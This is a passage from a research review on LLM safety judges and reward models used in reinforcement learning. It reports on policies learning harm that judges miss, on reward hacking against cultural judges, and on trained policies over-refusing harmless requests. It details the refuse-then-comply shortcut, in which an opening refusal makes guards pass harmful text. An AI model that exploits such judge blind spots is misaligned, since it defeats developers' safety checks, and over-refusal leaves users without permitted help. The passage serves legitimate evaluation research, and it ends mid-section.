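Lee and colleagues propose a validation protocol for such judges. Before training, the developer fixes the questions and picks the lowest threshold at which at least 95 per cent of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled examples are correct. The developer then tests the judge on a larger set of human-labelled answers to see which way it errs. During training, the developer tracks how much harm the judge confidently passes, and at the end people read a sample of what it passed. When the vendor updates the judge, the developer repeats the tests on labelled answers and the tracking, but keeps the old threshold if it still meets the rule. A different judge must go through the whole protocol again. Lee and colleagues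 fixed only the threshold rule before the study began, and based the other criteria on this one case.

On WildGuardTest, a public set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, or 11.2 per cent. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut confident misses to 1.9 per cent of the harmful answers, but the second judge would then read 63 per cent of all answers instead of 19.4 per cent. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 of the harmful answers.

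### Different judges miss the same answers

Replacing Jev with another judge would leave many of these misses in place. Lee and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3, a guard classifier from Meta, with its threshold set to pass on the same 19.4 per cent of answers. It confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful answers, and 15 of those were among Jev's 30. If the two judges erred independently, the expected overlap would be 30 × 29 / 267, or about 3. WildGuard, an open guard classifier, missed 33, including 16 of Jev's. Some of the overlap may come from wrong human labels, because if a harmless answer is labelled harmful, every judge that correctly calls it harmless is counted as missing it.

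Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern outside safety. They gave Jev and three inexpensive language models 5,003 grading decisions on material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. On most of the graded scales, the judges gave lower marks than the human raters, so part of their agreement may reflect rating conventions missing from the instructions.

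Large panels of judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Ten judges with this correlation provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the panel because majority voting diluted its verdicts with weaker, largely redundant ones.

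More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

### The share of missed harm and its amount

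Offline tests use a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. To follow Jev's misses during training, Lee and colleagues had two other models label the policy's answers. The main one was Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Neither model's labels affected the reward.

They then calculated two figures. The share is the percentage of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. The amount is the number of these confident misses as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts. (The paper's terms are gate-pass rate and passed-harm rate.)

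In the main Llama run, Jev's confident misses became rarer but made up a larger share of the harmful answers. Early in training, Qwen3Guard labelled about 103 of every 1,000 answers to harmful prompts as harmful, and Jev had confidently passed 15 of those. Later in training, the figures were 30 and 5. Confident misses fell by 64 per cent, from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of all answers to harmful prompts. Their share of the harmful answers rose from 14 to 18 per cent because the other harmful answers fell faster, by 72 per cent.

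Lee and colleagues call this concentration. They use "escape" for a statistically significant rise in the amount, which would mean the policy was producing more of the harm that Jev passes. A developer who looked only at the share could mistake concentration for escape and reject a reward that was working.

### Training on a probability

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps with GRPO, which TOMPA also uses. At each step, each model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. Two in five prompts were harmful, and the rest were general instructions or harmless requests that look risky. The comparisons below are between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299.

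With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to Qwen3Guard, with statistical significance in seven, and in 10 of the 11 according to gpt-oss. But the share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, which applied four definitions of harm to each run.

The table gives Qwen3Guard's estimates of passed harm for the Llama policy, with two runs for each reward. Attack success is the percentage of 300 requests for which the finished policy produced the harmful behaviour. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The starting model's attack success was 28.7 per cent.

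| Reward on harmful prompts | Passed harm, run 1 | Passed harm, run 2 | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev's probability, plus a helpfulness score on other prompts | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 6.0%, 7.7% |

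The plain probability reward made the policy less helpful. On ordinary instructions, the trained Llama policies beat the model they started from in only 23 and 34 per cent of comparisons. Adding a helpfulness score, also from Jev, raised these win rates to 59 and 53 per cent. The trained policies still refused too many harmless requests that look risky, especially with Qwen. One Qwen run with the helpfulness score refused 70 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent for the starting model.

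Results also varied a lot within a run. One policy trained on GPT-4o mini's verdicts had an attack success rate of 73.0 per cent at step 100 and 1.7 per cent at step 200. A developer who tested only one checkpoint could reach very different conclusions about that reward depending on which one they tested.

### Training on a yes-or-no verdict

For the yes-or-no reward, Lee and colleagues kept Jev and changed only how they used its output. An answer earned 1 if Jev's estimated probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose significantly in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets their definition of escape. HarmBench attack success still fell from 28.7 to about 16.5 per cent, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have approved the reward.

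The researchers' explanation starts with how GRPO uses scores. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight scores were equal in 92 per cent of the Llama policy's harmful-prompt groups, compared with 70 to 75 per cent when the reward was the probability. Where scores within a group did differ, they were much further apart with the yes-or-no reward, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 against 0.06. Lee and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no rewards give signals that are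 rare but too large.

The rarity seems to matter more than the size, because their training divides each group's scores by the standard deviation, which should cancel most of the difference in spread.

A worked example suggests why rare signals could let harm through. Suppose a policy writes seven refusals, to which Jev assigns a 0.001 probability of harm each, and one harmful answer, to which it wrongly assigns 0.04. With a yes-or-no reward, all eight pass and score 1, so nothing changes. With the probability as the reward, the harmful answer scores 0.96 and the others score 0.999. Dividing the harmful answer's difference from the mean by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65. Training therefore discourages the harmful answer even though Jev classifies it as safe.

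Now suppose all eight answers are harmful and Jev catches seven. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantage of a passing answer under yes-or-no rewards as √((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of the group that passes. Here q is 1/8, so the one answer that passes gets an advantage of +2.65, seven times what each passing answer gets when seven of the eight pass. A probability reward would also reinforce that answer strongly. The two rewards differ later, once the policy also writes refusals, because a probability can still score the refusals above the harmful answer, while a yes-or-no verdict gives both the same reward if both pass.

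This account depends on Jev giving the harmful answers it confidently misses a slightly higher probability of harm than it gives refusals. Lee and colleagues do not report whether it does. In a related result, *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that a graded reward ranks every pair of unequal answers correctly if it follows true quality exactly, while a yes-or-no reward can't separate two imperfect answers. The proof doesn't cover a judge with blind spots, because its scores don't follow true quality exactly.

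The experimental evidence is also thin. Lee and colleagues tested Jev's yes-or-no reward only on Llama, in two runs, and did not try an intermediate version with three or five grades. The rises with GPT-4o mini's verdicts were not significant, and on Qwen the same verdicts were followed by small falls. When the researchers split the prompts by topic, the increase in passed harm with Jev's verdicts was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the remaining prompts. The result on health prompts depends on Qwen3Guard alone, because the change there was not significant when measured with gpt-oss.

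Graded rewards can also fail badly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics. The reward was a judge's calibrated probability that a solution was correct, given without seeing the right answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the proportion of the smallest policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the proportion that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start had a smaller increase in wrong answers accepted.

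The contrast with Jev may be partly because any policy can score well by refusing harmful requests, whereas a very small model has no equally easy way to write a correct solution. Wang also trained without a KL penalty, while Lee and colleagues used a weak one.

A yes-or-no reward does not always increase missed harm, either. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with their own guard's verdict as the reward, 1 for safe and 0 for anything else. Two other judges rated 99.7 and 100 per cent of the resulting answers to a mostly harmful set of prompts as safe. But the policy refused 97 per cent of the prompts, up from 13 per cent, because nothing in the reward discouraged refusal. With so many refusals, the answers contained little harm for a judge to miss.

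The second reward gave unsafe answers at most −10, refusals at most −5, and all other answers a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. Refusals dropped to 5 per cent. WildGuard still rated 98.1 per cent of the answers safe, but the other judge, a much larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5 per cent safe. Qwen had also been stricter before training, so the gap doesn't show that the policy had learned to exploit WildGuard.

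### What people made of the missed harm

All the estimates of passed harm rely on Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss being right where Jev is wrong. To check this, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Sixty were answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3 per cent of these 60 (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 23.3). By these labels, Qwen3Guard overstates the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

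The labels are shaky because agreement between the two annotators was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator said so raises the figure from 13.3 to 33.3 per cent. The two annotators never agreed that a confident miss was harmful.

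If Qwen3Guard overstated the harm by the same factor throughout training, the true amounts would be much lower but would rise and fall in the same way. The audit can't confirm this, because it covered only the end of training. It also included no run with a yes-or-no reward, so no human has checked the apparent escape.

Across the audit, 10 of the answers that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only the same one. This could be a blind spot that even the best current judges share. But the annotators never agreed on any of the 10, so the judges may be right about some of them.

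A second judge was more useful on the answers Jev was unsure about. GPT-4o mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful answers in this group but also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 and flagged 26 per cent.

### Answers that open with a refusal

When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard as the reward, training exploited a more recognisable mistake in the judge. In one run, answers that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful fell from 8.8 to 0.4 per cent. But harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose significantly in that run, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, with gpt-oss judging harm. Most of the answers behind the rise begin with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. The rise in the second run was smaller and not significant, and no person checked either result.

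Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and called it the refusal-cue shortcut. They took answers that people had labelled harmful and inserted a short, polite refusal, leaving the harmful text unchanged. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original answer but judged it harmless with at least one of three refusal wordings added. As a control, they inserted three sentences that contained no refusal, such as an irrelevant fact about geography.

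The table shows how often each guard failed on the 282 harmful answers in their version of WildGuardTest when the sentence was placed at the start. The last column gives the failure rate after a repair.

| Guard | Refusal inserted | Control inserted | Refusal inserted, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
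| Llama-Guard-3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
| Llama-Guard-3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% | – |

WildGuard caught 67 per cent of the original harmful answers, and an attacker who could try all three wordings would reduce that to about 30 per cent. Fuller refusals changed WildGuard's verdict more often, from 4.63 per cent of the answers with a bare fragment to 21.35 per cent with a complete sentence and 37.72 per cent with the same sentence plus an apology. Refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer also worked, and on a second test set a refusal at the end was the most effective against WildGuard, at 59.39 per cent.

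The training data is a likely cause. Developers tend to collect safe answers from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless", so a guard can do well in training by treating refusal language as proof of safety. The two Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset with a wider range of safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or offer an alternative, and they reacted hardly more to refusals than to the control sentences. This comparison is only suggestive, because the guards differ in other ways.

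Qwen3Guard 8B did well in this test but missed nearly all the refuse-then-comply answers in the WildGuard runs, assuming gpt-oss was right about them. Feng and colleagues inserted stock sentences into existing text, whereas training in those runs had selected for whole answers that a guard would pass. A low failure rate on inserted sentences may therefore be a poor guide to how a guard handles answers that a policy has learned to write. Jev has not had Feng and colleagues' test, but Lee and colleagues added opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to the end of harmful answers, which changed at most 1.7 per cent of Jev's harmful verdicts and none of the confident ones.

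The repair switches off between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the guard's components, depending on the guard, without retraining it. Feng and colleagues searched for the attention heads and neurons that produce the shortcut, using up to 300 examples in which a refusal had changed the verdict, and permanently set them to zero. Across the seven repaired guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.39 to 3.44 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered answers barely changed. The repair also mostly worked for refusals in other positions and on two other datasets, although the GuardReasoner models stayed fairly vulnerable. Feng and colleagues did not use a repaired guard as a reward, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against one would still learn to refuse first and comply afterwards.

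## Reward models that judge cultural fit by surface cues

WildGuard often classified harmful answers as safe when they opened with an apology. Many reward models that judge cultural fit have a similar weakness, because their scores depend more on an answer's language or its mention of a country than on whether it describes local custom correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (not the TOMPA group) found this with a test they built, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB).

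### What CARB tests

Each of CARB's 8,576 prompts comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The prompts cover ten cultures, which the researchers label by language. Some labels combine several countries, such as "Arabic" for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

| Domain | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Reference collections on customs and etiquette |
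| Values | 2,496 | Questions from the World Values Survey |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text in several languages |

The researchers got the right answers by giving strong language models reference material about the relevant culture. They got many of the wrong answers by giving models material about a different culture, such as notes on American customs for a question about China. For the safety domain, they also used some models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

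In CARB, an answer is right if it matches the reference material, which generalises about whole countries. One prompt in the values domain is about how strongly a Japanese person would agree, on a scale from 1 to 10, that science and technology make life healthier and easier. The survey's figure for Japan is 8, so the right answer agrees strongly and the wrong ones are hostile to technology. But many people in Japan might give a low number. A reward model that does well on such questions predicts the typical opinion. It may also favour national stereotypes, and CARB does not test for that separately.

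Some of the reward models' apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels. Three students checked 200 sets of answers per culture, using source material and machine back-translations. The paper's main text reports over 80 per cent agreement, but the appendix gives 72.5 per cent on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate and 81.1 per cent on whether the wrong ones were false.

### How the reward models scored

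Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model used as a generative reward model, had the highest CARB score, at 76.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 came second with 75.9 per cent, and seven of the top ten models were generative. The best reward model that returns only a number was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 73.0 per cent. Adv-RM fooled that model in every sample that people judged, so a good CARB score is weak evidence of resistance to attack. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

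Scores were generally higher, and varied less between reward models, in languages with more training data. But the top ten reward models averaged higher in Thai (74.4 per cent) than in English (71.6 per cent). Each culture has its own set of questions, and some sets are probably harder than others.

Safety was the strongest domain, with most of the leading models near 80 per cent, and values was the hardest. Even at 80 per cent, a reward model ranks a wrong answer first on one safety prompt in five. The published Spanish example also suggests that some of the safety questions are easy to get right without recognising any harm. In the prompt, someone swears at the police for arresting a hacker. The right answer politely objects to the language, while a wrong one calls for more hacking, so a reward model that simply favoured polite disapproval would choose correctly.

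Generative reward models did unexpectedly badly on English linguistics. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the candidates were nearly equal, such as three courteous ways to decline an after-work invitation. Reward models that return only a number train on pairs, which makes them more sensitive to small differences. But when the candidates are that close, the label may reflect little more than one group's taste.

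CARB helps developers choose a reward model. When 20 reward models each picked the answer they scored highest out of 16, the rank correlation between CARB score and the quality of the chosen answers ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 across four policies and three cultural tests. For M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, CARB scores accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in results and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10 per cent. GPT-4o rated the open-ended answers in these tests, and its ratings closely matched those of native annotators.

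### Changing the fact or the surface

Zhang and colleagues tested what drives the scores by editing correct answers from the commonsense domain, using 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One edit changed the cultural fact but kept the culture's name. The other edits kept the fact but removed the culture's name, translated the answer into another language, or reworded it. A good reward model's score should change a lot when the fact is made false and only slightly after the other edits.

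The table shows a harmless example with invented scores. The prompt is a question, in English, about what guests should do when they arrive at a home in Japan.

| Answer | Model that follows the fact | Model that follows the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Guests in Japan take off their shoes." | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fact changed: "Guests in Japan keep their shoes on." | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Name removed: "Guests take off their shoes." | 4.8 | 3.5 |
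| Language changed: the original sentence in Spanish | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Reworded: "In Japan, visitors remove their shoes." | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The model that relies on surface cues deducts only 0.4 points for getting the custom wrong but 3 points for the switch from English to Spanish, so it scores the false English sentence 2.6 points above the true Spanish one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 93 per cent chance that a person would prefer the false sentence.

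Zhang and colleagues tested five reward models that return only a number and five generative ones. Only one of the first five and two of the generative ones reacted mainly to the fact, and these three had the highest CARB scores in their groups. The difference in benchmark score can be small. In the researchers' policy-training comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which reacted mainly to the fact, scored 66.6 per cent, while GRM-Llama3-8B, which reacted mainly to surface cues, scored 62.3 per cent.

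The Skywork model appears to be one of TOMPA's two targets. It can evidently detect a changed fact in an ordinary answer and still give a very high score to text that contains no facts.

A surface edit can lower a score for reasons other than gaps in the reward model's cultural knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that removing a culture's name can make an answer less clear. They also expect a change of language to lower the score, because reward models typically train on prompts and answers in the same language. Rewording has neither problem, and it changed the scores least. Stronger evidence of a fault is that surface edits could change a score more than a false statement did.

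The results for generative models are also less direct, because the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the answer instead of asking for a verdict. In the commonsense domain, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the models' actual verdicts. But translating a sentence changes its probability for reasons unrelated to culture, so the measure may exaggerate the effect of language.

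### The same answer in another language

A person may ask a question in one language and want the answer in another. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models handle this consistently by taking 100 prompts in each language, translating the answers into all ten languages and scoring every version against the original prompt. They then compared each score with that of the answer in the prompt's own language:

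consistency = exp(−k × |difference in score|).

Equal scores give a consistency of 1, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference between scores grows. With k at 1, a half-point difference gives 0.61 and a two-point difference gives 0.14.

Consistency was low for most prompt languages in every reward model tested, although the better models were more consistent overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts and showed bias with prompts in other languages. Two reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. Zhang and colleagues suspect pretraining is the cause, because Qwen models learn from a lot of Chinese text while Llama and Gemma learn mainly from English. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the pretraining data to check.

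*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that four reward models and four language-model judges give to the same answers professionally translated into 22 languages. Answers in languages with less training data can receive higher scores. This is compatible with CARB's finding that reward models are less accurate in such languages, since a model can overrate every answer in a language and also be poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

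A uniform bonus for one language is harmless when all the candidates are in that language, because only differences between scores matter. It becomes a problem if a developer uses a single cut-off score to filter training data in many languages. Bad answers in the favoured languages would then get through more easily, and an outside contributor could exploit this just by translating a submission into one of them.

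*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) studied a rule-based checker that accepts only answers that exactly match the expected one. Most of the checker's errors denied reward to correct answers, and the error rate varied by language. A policy can't exploit such errors to earn undeserved reward, but they still make training treat languages unequally. *Jury Duty* (2026), which studies judges of images, points out that developers reuse judges' verdicts as training data, so a cultural bias in one judge can carry over into later models.

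### Training a policy against a cultural judge

Researchers have begun to train policies on cultural scores, so a policy can learn whatever cues the scorer overrates. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups World Values Survey data into norms, retrieves the relevant norm for each prompt and uses a reward model to score how well the answer conforms to it. *CRISP* (2026) trains a reward model for situations where the cultural norm is unstated, then optimises a policy against that model.

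Zhang and colleagues looked for reward hacking in a run of this kind. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train an 8-billion-parameter policy based on Llama, and measured its progress on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the generative models that had reacted more to surface edits than to false facts.

The training reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell steeply over the rest of the 250 steps. The reward on the BLEnD questions was lower throughout and also fell. The policy's entropy, which measures how random its word choices are, dipped at first and then rose steadily from about step 50. Entropy normally falls as a policy settles on answers that score well.

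Zhang and colleagues interpret these curves as reward hacking in three stages, in which the policy first learned culturally suitable answers, then found simple, repetitive or random ones that also earned reward, and finally lost the useful behaviour it had learned.

The curves don't fit this account well. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the score while the true value falls, but in this run the score went down. If the policy found an exploit, the exploit scored lower than its earlier behavior. Unstable training could produce the same pattern, especially if the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to move the policy in a steady direction.

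The researchers also give no example of an answer that fooled the judge. Human ratings of the policy's answers at steps 100 and 250 would show whether quality fell, but diagnosing reward hacking would also require examples of bad answers that the judge scored highly. For now, this single run is better evidence that a weak cultural judge makes a poor reward than that a policy learned to exploit one. There are other signs that multilingual rewards can be exploited, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) proposes a way to reduce reward hacking when language models learn to translate.

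### Writing cultural criteria before judging

Zhang and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals to address the reliance on surface cues. The method trains a generative reward model to write its criteria before it compares two answers. The model lists what a person from the culture might look for, weights each criterion, and then assesses both answers against the list to choose the better one.

In one published case, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge which of two answers about Chinese etiquette was closer to reality. One answer was that guests usually arrive on time, and the other was that they often come slightly late because punctuality looks too eager. Before training, the model chose the answer about lateness, partly because its explanation was more detailed. After training, it weighted accuracy at 60 per cent, relevance at 30 and completeness at 10, and chose the answer about arriving on time, which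 the benchmark counts as right.

Training uses GRPO, with eight written judgements per pair of answers. A judgement gets 1 point for the right verdict and loses 1 for the wrong one. It also gets a bonus if its reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the right verdict. If that probability is 0.55 without any reasoning and 0.80 after the model writes its criteria, the bonus is 0.25. No local person rates the criteria, so a list that nobody in the culture would recognise can still get the bonus if it leads to the labelled answer.

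The table gives accuracy before and after this training, averaged over the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of each benchmark.

| Base model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 58.0% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
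| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 16.2 points on CARB and overtook Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 per cent on the same three languages. Most of that gain probably comes from the training data. RM-R1, a rival reasoning reward model of the same size, scored 54.6 per cent as released, but 75.5 per cent after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own data. That leaves a 3.3-point difference between the retrained RM-R1 and the model trained with the new method.

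The training data also resembles the test, since 15,459 of its 34,652 examples are ones the researchers set aside while building CARB. A model trained on them may partly learn how CARB's wrong answers tend to read, which would help less with cultural mistakes from other sources.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the perturbation test, the trained model was more sensitive to changed facts and less sensitive to surface edits than its base model. The effect of surface edits fell sharply once the model wrote structured criteria. These results are more direct evidence for the method than the benchmark gain, although they rely on the same indirect measure of probability as the first test of generative models.

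*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* balances the preferences of different communities during training, whereas Think-as-Locals is meant to make the judgement itself more careful. In tests covering seven countries, this balancing improved the reward model's performance on minority preferences by up to 7 points.

Written criteria could give a policy a new cue to exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat a scoring guide's keywords without doing the reasoning behind them, for instance by saying that they have ensured safety. A policy trained against Think-as-Locals might similarly learn to say that its advice respects local custom. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained judge on fixed pairs of answers and report no run in which a policy learned from it.

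### From wrong facts to attacks

CARB's wrong answers mostly come from models that received unsuitable notes or answered badly. No attacker searched for text that a particular reward model would overrate. Such a search would probably find worse errors, as Adv-RM and TOMPA did with reward models that had performed well on ordinary benchmarks.

A wrong cultural fact is also very different from a harmful answer, since someone who follows bad advice about punctuality risks little more than embarrassing a host. The perturbation test used only the commonsense domain, so it doesn't measure how much the right language or a familiar country name would raise the score of harmful advice. Reward models that react strongly to those cues are the obvious ones to test for this.

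*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests something closer to an attack. It gave language-model judges pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, some with answers designed to be hard to judge. The judges were less accurate and less stable on these adversarial pairs, and changing the language made the pairs harder still. Several judges changed their verdicts more often on the most difficult set when only the language changed.

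Mixed text also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 12.1 per cent of English comparisons, 14.9 per cent of Chinese ones and 18.1 per cent of mixed ones. People who write about technical subjects in Chinese often keep some terms in English, so mixed text can make verdicts less consistent even when nobody intends to deceive the judge. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, but this won't catch a judge that picks the same wrong answer both times.

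## Whether a fooled reward model gets past a cultural layer

In a system with a cultural layer, a harmful answer that the reward model overrates still has to get past that layer, which was built for another purpose. Whether it does depends on where the layer sits in the system and how much the layer's mistakes overlap with the reward model's. None of the papers discussed here attacks a reward model inside such a system, so the evidence is indirect, drawn from the designs of these systems and tests of their parts.

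Developers have built cultural layers by mixing local preferences into training data, attaching small models or modules to a finished language model, and filtering its answers. The systems described below have no explicit reward model in the cultural layer, so an attack like Adv-RM has no reward model there to target. False preferences can still enter in other ways.

### Local preferences mixed into the training data

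For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language. They marked a prompt as "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if recognising it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One local example is a Filipino question that assumes an indigenous group should not go to school. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local.

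For training, the researchers had a language model reword a small sample of these prompts. Two models answered each new prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These pairs made up 15 per cent of a larger preference dataset in six languages. The researchers used the full dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the finished model's answers harmful.

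| Safety examples in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The reported reductions imply that the starting model gave harmful answers to about 26 per cent of local prompts and 36 per cent of global ones. Surprisingly, training on local harms alone worked best for both kinds of prompt. The researchers cannot fully explain this, and the advantage was much smaller without the DPO step. The results still show that training on local safety data need not reduce general safety.

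DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, so GPT-4's mistakes take the place of a reward model's. If GPT-4 ranks a harmful answer higher because it misses a local insult, training makes that answer more likely. GPT-4 also rated the finished models, and it would probably miss the same insult again. Native speakers who checked a sample rated 56.7 per cent of the starting model's answers harmful and 30.5 per cent of the DPO model's. GPT-4's ratings were 30.8 and 14.4 per cent. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but the native speakers found about twice as much harm remaining after training.

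Mixed training also leaves no separate component to stop a bad answer later. Suppose a developer adds best-of-16 selection with a general reward model. At a harm rate of 7.6 per cent, if harmful answers were spread evenly over prompts and candidates, 72 per cent of the sets of 16 would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^16). Harmful answers probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figure. But on those prompts, a reward model that overrates harmful answers would often have one to select.

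*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses preference pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong by design, so no judge has to decide which answer is better. The researchers first built a database of 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 laws and policies from 50 countries. GPT-4-turbo proposed the entries, language models including GPT-4-turbo checked them against web sources and their own knowledge, and local annotators did a final check. The researchers then generated 45,746 preference pairs. In some, the rejected answer uses the right norm but responds in the wrong way, for example by helping with something offensive without a warning. In others, it responds in the right way but gets the norm wrong. It might claim, for example, that a green hat is an offensive gift in China because it insults the elderly, when the actual reason is that it alludes to infidelity.

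A false preference could enter this system through a wrong norm in the database or a generated answer that doesn't match its label. The local annotators check the norms but not every generated answer.

DPO on these pairs produced a 7-billion-parameter model that gave the right type of response to 73.1 per cent of test queries, compared with 27.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Its share of harmless answers on general safety tests also rose, from 59.3 to 96.5 per cent on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless prompts and from 74.2 to 80.2 per cent on BeaverTails, as judged by GPT-4-turbo.

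The trained model's facts were less reliable. A language model with web access could verify only 64 per cent of the norms the trained model cited. When the wrong-norm pairs were left out of training, that figure fell to 47 per cent, although the trained model still usually chose the right type of response. Training on pairs that differ only in the type of response can therefore produce answers that sound culturally aware but cite norms that don't exist. A cultural scorer that gives credit for mentioning a country's customs might rate such answers highly.

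### Community models and control tokens

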